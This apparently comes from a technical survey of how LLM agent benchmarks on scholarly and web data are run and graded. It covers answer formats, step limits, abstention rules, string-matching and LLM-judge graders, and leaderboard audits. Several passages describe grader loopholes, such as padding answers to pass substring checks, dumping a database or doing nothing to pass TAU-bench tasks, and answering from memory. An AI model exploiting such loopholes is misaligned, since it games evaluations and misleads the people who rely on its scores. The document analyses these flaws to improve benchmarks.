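In this invented example, an agent is asked "How often is this scholar's best-known paper cited?", where "best-known" means most cited. In September 2023, the scholar's paper A has 1,200 citations and paper B has 1,150, so the answer in the key is 1,200. By September 2024, A has 1,300 and B has 1,600. The table shows what a careful agent would find at that point.

| Environment | What the agent finds | Exact match with 1,200 |
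|---|---|---|
| Live service | B, with 1,600 | No |
| Copy from September 2023 | A, with 1,200 | Yes |
| Fixed collection with citation links | Perhaps 700, because many citing papers are outside the collection | Only if the key counted the same way |
| Date-limited index, reading the stored total | B, with 1,600, unless the tool recalculates the total | No |
| Date-limited index, counting the citing papers | A, with about 1,200, plus any older papers added since | Perhaps |
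| Cached response from 2023 | A, with 1,200 | Yes |
| Simulated response | Any plausible number | Almost certainly not |

On the live service, both the number and the paper have changed. A 10% margin wouldn't help, since 1,600 is a third more than 1,200. Adding "as of September 2023" to the question makes it fair, but then the agent needs a way to look up old counts. An agent that remembered 1,200 from its training data would be marked correct without calling the API.

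Testers could also update the answer key. SoAyBench stores a program for each question, so a tester could run that program on the live service just before the agent starts and use the result as the gold answer. The agent in the example would then be marked correct. But agents tested in different months would still query different databases, so a gap between their scores might reflect differences in the data as well as in the agents.

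### What to publish for a rerun

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model on the same coding benchmark. The reports had used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading they still couldn't tell which score to cite. This led them to write *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, which audits eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks without agents. Each paper was scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on each applicable field, and these scores were averaged. The agent papers averaged 0.38 overall and the others 0.66.

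| Field | What a paper should give | Average for the eight agent papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, choice of questions, version of the grader | 0.56 |
| Scaffold and environment | Prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact software | 0.44 |
| Model settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per question, date of the run | 0.56 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 |

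AgentBench, which contains the Freebase task, scored highest, at 0.70. A single auditor scored the papers, and some decisions were close. With a stricter rule for model settings, AgentBench would have scored 0.60 and the average for the eight papers would have been 0.36. The scores measure only what the papers disclose, so a careful experiment with a brief description can score low.

None of the eight papers identified its software environment by a *digest*, a code calculated from the files, which changes if any of them does. Several instead gave a tag, a label that maintainers can later attach to different files. The date of the run also matters, because companies sometimes put a new model behind an old name. Prices change too, so Bragg and colleagues calculate every agent's cost from one saved price list.

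For a scholarly benchmark, even a digest isn't enough, because two testers running identical software will get different data if it calls the live AMiner. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template has no separate field for the state of an outside database. For a copy or a fixed collection, benchmark authors should publish the data, or at least its date and a digest, along with the search software and its settings. For a date-limited index, they should state the limit, the rule for papers that have both a preprint date and a journal date, and whether the limit also applies to citation totals. Rerunning a test that used a cached service requires the cache and the exact version of any simulator.

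Testers can't recreate the original conditions on a live service, but they can save what happened. For tasks on the live web, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends recording the time and the sources that the agent retrieved. If the log includes every full response, other researchers can check whether the agent read the figure 1,600 in the scholar's record or made it up. They can't use the log to test a new agent fairly, because that agent may make calls that the log doesn't cover.

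## Ending the episode and handing in the answer

An agent can find the right record in a frozen database and still score zero, because the grader usually scores only the answer the agent submits. Designers define the action that ends an episode in different ways, and most of these definitions deny credit to some agents that have the answer.

### What the agent hands in

In the Wikipedia interface of Yao and colleagues, the agent ends the episode by calling `finish[answer]`. The answer can be any text, including a fact the agent remembered and never looked up. Other environments are stricter. The agent in *SymAgent* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) answers questions from a knowledge graph and hands in a list of entities. Some other environments require JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The table shows how an answer to the question about the first author's school might look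 in five environments.

| Environment | Termination action | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia interface | A call with text | `finish[Tsinghua University]` |
| AgentBench's knowledge graph | A pointer to a stored result | `Final Answer: #3` |
| SymAgent | A call with a list of entities | `finish(Tsinghua University, Princeton University)` |
| AISE-Bench's own workflow | A JSON object | An answer with links, plus its references |
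| *Knowledge Graphs as Files* | A JSON object with nothing around it | `{"node_ids": [123, 456]}` |

The pointer refers to variable #3, which contains entities from the database, so the grader can compare them with the gold entities without deciding whether "Tsinghua" means "Tsinghua University". The drawback, as in the rocket-engine question, is that an agent can't type an answer it already knows.

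Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRL*, give an example from the same task. The question was how many religious practices belong to both Tibetan Buddhism and Taoism. The model GLM-4-9B worked out the right answer by reasoning, without the tool calls that the task requires. It then repeatedly stated its conclusion in a form that the environment didn't accept, and failed. A zero is arguably the right score on a test of exploring a graph, but it doesn't distinguish this model from one that had no idea of the answer.

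With pointers, the agent also has to keep track of what each number stands for. In the original AgentBench, the software dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded about 3,500 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). An agent could then still point to #0 but no longer see how it had made that result.

When the answer is a list of entities, the agent also needs to know how many to include. Bai and colleagues compared two versions of this instruction on 750 questions about products, papers and medicine. One allowed up to 100 records, while the other asked for 20 and told the agent to check its first choice carefully and then add other plausible candidates. With the second version, the share of correct records among the first 20 rose from 61.9% to 71.3% in one scaffold and from 57.6% to 68.8% in another. The first record was correct slightly less often, by 2.3 and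 0.8 points. The model and data were the same throughout, so changing a few sentences about the answer moved one of the main results by about ten points.

Agents in that study often found the right record but ranked it too low. The list contained a correct record for 46% to 58% of the questions that the main system got wrong, depending on the graph.

### Format rules and second chances

A strict format tests both an agent's knowledge and its ability to follow instructions. In AgentBench's database task, the agent has to write its queries and final answer in exact patterns. A single reply that matches no pattern ends the episode as a failure, which happened in 53.3% of episodes. Liu and colleagues suggest that some models had seen a similar format in training and reverted to it. If so, training on a similar task could lower a model's score.

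These 27 models dated from 2023 or earlier, and many were small. In the AgentRL version of the database task, which uses structured tool calls, the newer Qwen2.5-14B handed in an answer in 95.7% of episodes before any extra training. The better model and the new interface probably both helped.

The conventions can also conflict within one benchmark. The AgentRL prompt for the knowledge graph task requires the agent to write its final answer as an ordinary message and make no more tool calls. The prompt for the database task requires the agent to submit its answer through a tool and not write it in the message. A model that followed either convention on both tasks would fail one of them.

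How much a format error lowers an agent's score depends on whether the agent gets another try. Bai and colleagues accept only the JSON object, and an attempt that ends with a tool call or any other text fails. Their software then starts a new attempt, and no question in their tests needed more than three. Suppose a model breaks the format at random in 10% of attempts. It would lose 10% of the questions on format alone if it had one attempt at each, but only 0.1% if it had three. Two benchmarks with the same format rule could therefore give the same model different scores, and a reader needs to know the retry rule to compare them.

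### Running out of steps

Every environment needs a step limit, because a stuck agent could otherwise go on forever. Yao and colleagues allowed 7 steps for HotpotQA and 5 for FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and found that more steps didn't improve the results. AgentBench allows 15 actions on the knowledge graph, about twice as many as the rocket-engine example needs.

Liu and colleagues counted how episodes ended and averaged the results over their 27 models. The percentages in the table are shares of all episodes, and "completed" includes wrong answers.

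| Ending | Knowledge graph | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 30.1% | 37.9% |
| Reached the limit or kept repeating itself | 67.9% | 8.0% |
| Broke the format | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| Chose an action that doesn't exist | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Conversation too long for the model | 2.0% | 0.7% |

They take the limit failures as a sign of weak reasoning over many turns. That may be true of most of these failures, but the zeros in the knowledge-graph column are suspicious. Some of these models scored close to zero on the task, so it is hard to believe that none of them ever wrote a malformed call. More likely, the environment let the agent continue after such an error, and the episode eventually ended at the limit. GLM-4-9B, which kept repeating its answer in the wrong form, seems to have failed in much this way. A count of how episodes ended may therefore not show what first went wrong.

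Training can fix much of this. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with AgentRL, which uses reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. On the knowledge graph, the share of episodes that reached the limit fell from 21.3% to 3.3%, while the share that ended with an answer rose from 74.7% to 94.7%. The overall success rate rose from 35.3% to 72.8%. Among episodes with an answer, it rose from about 47% to about 77%, so the model had learned to find better answers as well as to finish more often.

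A success rate alone doesn't separate wrong answers from episodes that ended without a valid answer. In the same experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 59.8% of the knowledge-graph questions, but on only 38.2% with extended thinking. Counting how the episodes ended would show whether it reasoned worse with extended thinking or handed in fewer valid answers.

How common an ending looks also depends on whether researchers report it as a share of episodes or of failures. In the SymAgent tests, Liu and colleagues report that the step limit caused 1.89%, 23.08% and 39.53% of errors on three question sets. Based on the published accuracy and number of questions, these are 1 of 53 errors, 30 of 130 and 34 of 86, or 0.4%, 9.5% and 17% of all questions. The last figure is still high, and it comes from a set of film questions that the agent had not trained on, each of which needs three steps through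 the graph.

Some scaffolds include a fallback for agents that reach their limit without answering. On HotpotQA, one version of Yao and colleagues' software discarded such episodes, asked the model to answer from memory 21 times, and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 27.4% to 35.1%. Since the fallback affects only episodes without an answer, at least 7.7% of the episodes must have ended without one. The gain is useful to someone who wants an answer, but it comes from the model's memory rather than from using Wikipedia.

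Time limits can make an agent fail because the model responds slowly. Bai and colleagues allow 300 turns and 30 minutes for each attempt. The turn limit hardly matters, because their agent typically makes about ten calls. But in one of their experiments the model took a median of 87 seconds per request, compared with 33 seconds in the main experiment. One question ran out of time in all three attempts, possibly because the server was busy, and was counted as wrong.

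### The agent that was graded half the time

If grading starts only after a particular ending, an agent that ends the episode differently may never be graded. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that this had happened with TAU-bench Airline on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents that also publishes their full trajectories. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent changes flight bookings for a customer played by a language model.

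HAL had run nine models in both the Tool-Calling scaffold, which was written for this benchmark, and the Generalist scaffold, which is meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks (of 50) that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. This seemed to show that a general-purpose agent does much worse on a specialised task.

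TAU-bench computes a score only when the episode ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist works through the task in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. If it has transferred the customer along the way, the grader runs. Otherwise, the simulated customer usually doesn't answer the closing message with the stop signal, so the grader never checks the database and the software stores a score of zero.

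When the grader checks an episode, it repeats the gold actions in the same environment that the agent used, and the software adds them to the record of the agent's actions. From these records, Liu inferred that the grader had run in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. The skipped episodes typically contained nine actions and ended with a message to the customer rather than by hitting a limit.

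Liu then graded the skipped episodes by replaying the agent's actions and applying TAU-bench's rule, without running any model again. The Generalist's accuracy across all its runs rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the 13-point gap became a tie. The table shows five of the models, with Tool-Calling regraded the same way.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, every episode graded |
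|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The scaffolds tie only when all nine models are taken together. The Generalist still trails with seven of them, usually by a few points but by 11 with o3. Each model has between 40 and 82 Generalist episodes, so the small gaps mean little. The scaffolds also differ in other ways. For example, Tool-Calling has the airline's policy in its prompt, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it.

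A more serious objection to the correction is that most of the gain comes from tasks in which the gold solution only reads the database. TAU-bench passes these whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing could pass. Liu replies that the same lenient rule had always applied to Tool-Calling. This is a fair defense of the comparison, but it doesn't show that the Generalist served those customers well. The better evidence comes from tasks that require a change to the database, where the Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 of the newly passed episodes, the agent had made the required change, but the leaderboard had counted the episode as a failure.

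The same thing could happen in any test that waits for a `finish` call or a line starting with "Final Answer". An agent that wrote a good answer as an ordinary message and then stopped would score zero. Repairing the score would also be harder than it was for the airline, because a question-answering agent changes nothing in its database. Replaying its calls would show what it read but not what it concluded. Somebody would have to look for the answer in its last message and decide whether it was meant to be final.

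Liu found three other errors in HAL and a second leaderboard, τ²-bench:

- HAL's cost column counted some model calls twice. Of 134 runs, 70 showed exactly double the true cost and 46 the right one, so the error changed how the agents compared. One run listed at $149.98 had really cost $74.99.
- HAL stored the grader's traces as the agent's own actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete gold sequence.
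- Regrading old τ²-bench trajectories with newer software could change their scores. A faulty check made four files lose between 59 and 82 points without an error message. Even a correct and announced fix moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Regrading is easy to get wrong, as the audit shows. Its first version searched only the end of each record for the grader's traces and missed 73 Generalist episodes that had them in the middle. Liu later published a correction.

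HAL's maintainers reproduced the three errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, including one that the Generalist's scores are a lower bound. They did not change the archived numbers. As a safeguard, Liu proposes printing beside every score the share of episodes that the grader checked. Any reader who saw "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have noticed the problem. Scholarly benchmarks could adopt this with almost no effort and without other changes.

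### Stopping too early or too late

In a scaffold that plans all its calls in advance, the episode ends when the plan is complete. A step-by-step agent has to decide when it has enough information. It may miss a namesake or half of a list if it stops too early, but if it goes on too long, it wastes money and may reach the limit before handing in a good answer it already has.

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of limiting their agent, GPT-6-Luna, to one program per question. The agent normally writes and runs several short programs to search a knowledge graph, reading the results of each before writing the next. Under the limit, it could still search the files with simpler commands. It put a correct record first for 69.0% of 710 questions, compared with 75.2% without the limit and 68.3% with no programs at all. A single program therefore helped very little, and almost all of the benefit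 came from being able to look at a result and try again.

The agent with the tight budget also cost about a third more per question and made more calls in total, with a median of 12 against 10. Limiting one tool can lead an agent to use others that do the job less well.

The average number of calls is a poor measure of whether an agent stops at the right time, because a better agent doesn't necessarily search longer. On the full set of 7,108 questions, GPT-6-Astra put a correct record first 82.1% of the time and typically made nine calls, while GPT-6-Luna did so 71.5% of the time and typically made ten. Astra, the stronger model, presumably chose its calls better. It would be more useful to measure how often an agent kept searching after it had seen the answer, and how often it stopped without having seen it.

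The way developers train a model can also affect when it stops. In AgentRL, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and running out of turns costs 0.2. Suppose an agent is 50% sure of its answer. One more call would raise its chance of being right to 70%, but with a 25% risk that it runs out of turns. Answering now is worth 0.5 on average. Continuing is worth

`0.75 × 0.7 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.475`

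so the agent should answer now. Without the penalty, continuing would be worth 0.525, and it should make the call.

SymAgent's training, like SoAyBench's preference for the shortest gold path, discourages calls made only to check something. When two attempts at a question earn the same positive reward, the software keeps the shorter one as a training example. The reward is the share of the correct entities that the agent hands in, with no deduction for wrong ones. Together, these rules encourage an agent to search briefly and then hand in a long list.

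### Declining to answer

Most of these environments have no action for declining to answer. An agent can write `finish[unknown]`, but exact-match scoring normally gives that zero, the same as a wrong answer. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, even though many users would prefer the admission.

Designers can change this by making wrong answers cost something. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs w and declining earns 0, an agent that is right with probability p should answer only when

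`p − w(1 − p) > 0,  that is,  p > w / (1 + w)`

With w = 1, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with w = 0.25, when it is more than 20% sure. The right value depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the intended users, which has to be judged and can't be looked up in the database. The agent also needs to know the rule to decide how cautious to be.

FEVER instead makes lack of evidence one of the possible answers. The agent has to say whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information, and it gets full credit for correctly reporting a lack of evidence. But the label describes what Wikipedia contains, and the agent sees only what its searches return. If it looks under the wrong title, it may report that evidence is missing when another search would have found it.

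To decline sensibly, an agent also needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In another version of their software, Yao and colleagues had the model first answer from memory 21 times, and the software turned to Wikipedia only if no answer made up at least half of the total. On FEVER this scored 64.6%, compared with 60.9% for always using Wikipedia and 60.4% for always taking the most common answer from memory. Disagreement between the answers was therefore a useful sign of when to consult Wikipedia. An agent could use the same sign to decide when to decline, although a model that had learned a false fact might repeat it all 21 times and show no disagreement.

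## Scoring the final answer

If an agent answers "Tsinghua University, Beijing" and the gold answer is "Tsinghua University", a person would accept it immediately, but a program needs a rule for comparing the two. Depending on which common rule it uses, this answer can earn full marks, part marks or nothing.

### Comparing two strings

Call the agent's answer a and the gold answer g. Plain exact match gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. Normalised match first applies the same tidying function n to both:

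`match(a, g) = 1 if n(a) = n(g), otherwise 0`

Benchmarks that report "exact match" usually clean up answers before comparing them, but to different degrees. The grader in *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of agents that browse websites, ignores case, accents and extra spaces, and strips formatting marks and punctuation from the ends of an answer.

The required-substring rule gives 1 if n(g) appears anywhere inside n(a), so the agent can put other words around its answer. Plain substring matching would also match "10" inside "100". *TimeWarp* avoids this by accepting only matches that begin and end at word boundaries.

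Token F1 gives part marks for shared words. Let c be the number of words that the two answers share, and let |a| and |g| be their lengths in words. Then

`P = c / |a|,   R = c / |g|,   F1 = 2PR / (P + R)`

P and R are precision and recall, counted here in words. If the gold answer is "Tsinghua University", then "Tsinghua University, Beijing" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8. "Peking University" is wrong, but it shares the word "University" with the gold answer, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

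| Agent's answer | Right? | Exact | Normalised | Substring | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| tsinghua university. | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tsinghua University, Beijing | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Tsinghua | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 清华大学 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Peking University | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tsinghua University or Peking University | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
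| Not Tsinghua University | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

Exact match and normalised match pass none of the wrong answers here, but they fail several right ones. The substring rule passes an answer that hedges between two schools and another that denies the right one. Token F1 gives "Not Tsinghua University" the same score as "Tsinghua University, Beijing", so no pass mark could separate them. It also gives "University" 0.67. An agent that answered "University" to every question about a school would get two-thirds of the marks whenever the gold answer was a two-word name like "Tsinghua University".

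A list of accepted answers helps the grader recognize variants of a name, such as "Tsinghua" and "清华大学". The grader compares the agent's answer with each entry and keeps the best score. Scholarly databases store aliases for institutions, so a program could fill in much of the list, but someone would have to remove aliases that belong to more than one institution.

### ReAct's right answers in the wrong words

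The 27.4% that Yao and colleagues reported for their Wikipedia agent on HotpotQA was an exact-match score, and 29% of the roughly 50 failures they sampled were right answers in other words. If the same was true of all the failures, the share of right answers was

`0.274 + 0.29 × 0.726 ≈ 0.48`

This estimate is very rough. With a sample of 50, the true share of such failures could be from about 18% to 43%, which puts the corrected score between 41% and 58%. The researchers also judged the failures themselves and put each one into a single category.

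The same model, reasoning step by step without tools, scored 29.4% by exact match. In a sample of its failures, 28% were also correct answers worded differently, so its corrected score is about 49%. Exact match made both methods look much worse than they probably were, but it had little effect on the comparison between them.

A matching answer can also rest on invented facts. Yao and colleagues read 50 successes from each method and found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of the agent's and 14% of the comparison method's. Excluding that share of successes gives 25.8% for the agent and 25.3% for the comparison method, which reverses their order. The difference is far too small to confirm with samples of this size, but the reversal is a reason not to read much into a two-point lead in matching answers.

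### Lists

Precision and recall also work for sets. If A is the set of items the agent hands in and G is the gold set, then

`P = |A ∩ G| / |A|,   R = |A ∩ G| / |G|`

where |A ∩ G| is the number of items in both. Suppose the gold answer to the question about the *ReAct* author's education lists Tsinghua and Princeton, and the agent gives only Tsinghua. Its precision is 1, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.67. A rule that required the whole list would give it zero.

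A benchmark needs to measure both precision and recall. If it measured only recall, an agent could submit a very long list without penalty, and if it measured only precision, an agent could submit just the one item it was sure of. This mistake still appears in new graders. *Veritas* (2026), which audits official grading programs, describes a biology task that asks for a list of genes. The task's grader computes precision over the true genes only, so wrong genes don't lower the agent's score.

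The grader has to decide whether two items are the same before it can count shared items. If the items are names, all the problems in the table above apply to every item in the list. Identifiers avoid most of these problems, which is a good reason to ask for identifiers when the agent has them.

### WebArena's three rules

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, chose a rule for each question instead of one for the whole benchmark. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of shopping, forum, software-development and content-management sites. For tasks that ask for information, it has three rules:

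- `exact_match` requires the answer to be identical to the gold one.
- `must_include` requires the gold text to appear somewhere in the answer. It suits questions that need several items, such as a customer's name and email address.
- `fuzzy_match` asks GPT-4 whether the two answers mean the same thing. The prompt asks it to help a teacher grade a student, and only the verdict "correct" earns the mark. "Partially correct" earns nothing.

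The researchers checked 40 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. They also tested whether GPT-4 could recognise the same value in different formats, using 900 generated cases with dates and 900 with durations, and it made no mistakes. This was a sensible test because 60% of the questions GPT-4 judged had a date or duration as their answer.

Testing whether a judge recognises that "2:58" means "2 hours 58 minutes" does not test whether it can add two durations. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a WebArena question about the time needed to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The gold answer is 63 minutes. An agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge accepted it.

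For impossible tasks, where the gold answer is "N/A", the judge accepted an empty reply. The substring rule also let agents pass with irrelevant material around the answer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. They found the extreme case of padding in TAU-bench, the customer-service test described earlier. An agent that printed the entire database passed 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the database contained some of the gold answers. An agent that did nothing passed 6.0%.

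*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that WebArena's answer matching also rejected correct answers, which accounted for 5 of 23 failed episodes. One task asked for the posts among a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, and the agent had correctly listed all five. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers may partly cancel out in an average, but the scoring will still favor agents that write long answers and penalize those that rephrase what they read.

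A later revision, *WebArena Verified*, checked all 812 tasks. It repaired faulty graders, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring matching with comparisons that depend on the type of data. These changes reduced false failures by about 11% for the one agent the researchers tested.

The revision also drops the LLM judge. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, exact comparison of structured answers is more stable and easier to reproduce. The revised tasks therefore specify the answer format or ask for something a program can check. An agent that used to return only a product name now returns a JSON object with an action type, a status and a list of results. If it finds nothing, it reports a specific error, such as "not found", instead of "N/A".

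This moves some of the difficulty from the grader to the agent, which can now fail because its answer is badly formatted. ServiceNow considers this a small risk because modern models rarely have trouble writing valid JSON. That is probably true now, but it was not true of many models that AgentBench tested in 2023. *WebChoreArena* (2025) keeps the old approach and uses all three of WebArena's rules, with GPT-4o as the judge.

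### How often judges are wrong

The most useful measurements of grader error on short factual answers come from Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. They took 998 answers that five older systems, including GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot, had given to trivia and search questions. Two annotators labelled 400 of these after looking up the facts, without seeing the gold answers. The table shows the average credit each grader gave to wrong answers and withheld from right ones.

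| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Token F1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Gold answer appears in the reply | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| LLM judge, right or wrong | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| FactForm, their own grader | 0.07 | 0.08 |

No doubt the figure for exact match is so bad partly because chatbots tend to answer in sentences. In a pilot study with two newer models, exact match rejected 42% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Its strictness depends greatly on how the agent phrases its answers.

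The judges were also too strict, mainly because they relied on an incomplete or outdated list of gold answers. During development, Feng and colleagues had 26 answers that the original labels marked wrong but their annotators found to be right. Judges that saw only the gold answers gave these an average score of about 0.3, while judges that also saw relevant Wikipedia facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

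FactForm builds on this result. It accepts an answer that matches the gold list, and otherwise consults a short note on the facts. A model writes the note from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence which evidence the model finds. The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the form into a score. Grading this way costs about four times as much as with an ordinary judge, and the simple right-or-wrong judge made fewer errors on answers that the original labels marked right.

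This method would need to change for a scholarly benchmark with frozen data, because Wikipedia may be more recent than the data. The grader should get its facts from the same frozen copy that the agent searched.

Other recent measurements also find that judges reject too many answers, at least when answers leave room for interpretation. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, people compared a judge's verdicts with their own. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so it would have given 62.1% to a model that people scored at 72.0%. Many of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the gold answer. In a smaller check on 250 short questions, *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found a judge to be 92% accurate.

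Judges do far better when the answer is a whole number. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts on exam questions with those of a deterministic program and found that they agreed in 99.31% of 70,431 attempts. When they disagreed, GPT-5 was more lenient 351 times and stricter 132 times. However, the program couldn't find a final answer in about a quarter of the original 95,072 attempts, so a grader that compares numbers also needs a reliable way to extract the right number from the reply.

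People also disagree about answers, which limits how well any judge can do. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. When two judges disagreed about an answer, the humans disagreed 27% of the time, more than eight times as often as when the judges agreed. Running two judges and sending their disagreements to a person is therefore a good use of a small annotation budget.

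Adding more LLM judges helps less than one might hope, because their errors are correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares 32 models' judgments with human labels on three sets of questions about whether one text follows from another or explains it. All 32 models were wrong on 38, 8 and 4 items in the three sets. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item. The majority vote beat the best single model on only one set.

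### Links and judged answers in AISE-Bench

AISE-Bench scores an agent's sources and its text separately. Zhang and colleagues score the sources by computing precision and recall over the links in the answer. To score the text, two LLM judges each compare it with the gold answer and give two marks between 0 and 1. *Correctness* is the share of the agent's answer that is accurate and relevant, much like precision. *Completeness* is the share of the gold answer's key points that the agent covers, much like recall. The table shows some of the systems.

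| System and model | Link precision | Link recall | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLAY2PROMPT, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| AvaTaR, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| ReAct, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Benchmark's workflow, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Benchmark's workflow, Qwen3-235B | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Benchmark's workflow, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
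| Benchmark's workflow, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The links score lower than the text for every system that has both scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that link matching substantially underestimates answer quality. It surely does in some cases, because an agent that cites a different but equally good paper gets no credit for the link. But the conclusion assumes that the judges score the text correctly. The judges also compare each answer with the gold text, so gaps in the gold answer can lower both kinds of score.

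ReAct has the lowest link scores of the systems that use Gemini 3 Pro, yet its text is rated almost as highly as the best, possibly because it filled in more of its answers from the model's memory. A third judged score, *faithfulness*, measures how closely an answer keeps to what the API calls returned, and ReAct gets 0.74, compared with 0.85 for PLAY2PROMPT. CodeAct, an agent that writes its calls as Python code, has the highest faithfulness (0.93) but a correctness of only 0.51. A faithful answer can still be wrong, for example when an agent retrieves the wrong Shunyu Yao and summarises his profile accurately.

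Perplexity's research agent scored 0.37 for correctness and 0.43 for completeness. It searched the web, while the gold answers came from the benchmark's own API calls. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a low correctness score means that the gold answer doesn't support some of the content, but that content may still be true.

#### Testing the judges

To choose the judges, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to pick the better answer in each of 173 pairs. The annotators saw the answers in random order without the systems' names. The researchers then measured how well three candidate judges agreed with the annotators' choices.

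One measure uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength s_i such that

`P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / ( e^(s_i) + e^(s_j) )`

The researchers fitted the model to the pairwise judgements and calculated how closely the resulting scores correlated with human preferences. They also used a pairwise AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

| Judge | Bradley–Terry correlation | Pairwise AUC |
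|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.74 | 0.72 |

All three are clearly better than guessing, but with 173 pairs, the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The benchmark uses the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's marks.

The test shows that the judges can often tell which of two answers people prefer. It doesn't show that an answer marked 0.6 is 60% correct, since a judge that took 0.2 off every mark would agree with people just as well. The researchers also chose pairs of similar length to keep length from influencing the comparison. The test therefore would not have revealed whether a judge favours long answers, and answers in the benchmark can differ in length.

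#### Judges that also compete

The two judges, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also write some of the answers being scored. Gemini 3 Pro writes them for seven of the 14 systems in the benchmark and DeepSeek-V3.2 for one. Feng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models tend to favour their own text. Hiding the systems' names would not prevent this, because a model may favour a style that resembles its own.

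If Gemini scores its own answers too highly, all seven of its systems should benefit about equally, so the bias should have little effect on the comparison between PLAY2PROMPT and ReAct. It matters more when comparing models. In the benchmark's own workflow, Gemini leads Qwen by about 0.08 in correctness and 0.07 in completeness. If Gemini scored its own answers 0.05 too high, the average of the two judges would rise by 0.025, which would account for about a third of that lead.

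The link scores are a useful check because they don't depend on a judge. Gemini has higher recall than Qwen but slightly lower precision, so some of its lead seems real, though it looks smaller than in the judges' marks. DeepSeek was one of the judges, but its answers were still rated below Qwen's, so any bias towards its own answers wasn't enough to change that order.

All three candidate judges were also contestants, so choosing Qwen instead would not have solved the problem. The researchers could have used a judge from outside the competition or published each judge's scores separately. If Gemini gave its own answers much higher scores than DeepSeek gave them, but the two judges agreed on the other models' answers, readers would have good reason to suspect bias.

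### Audits of failures and passes

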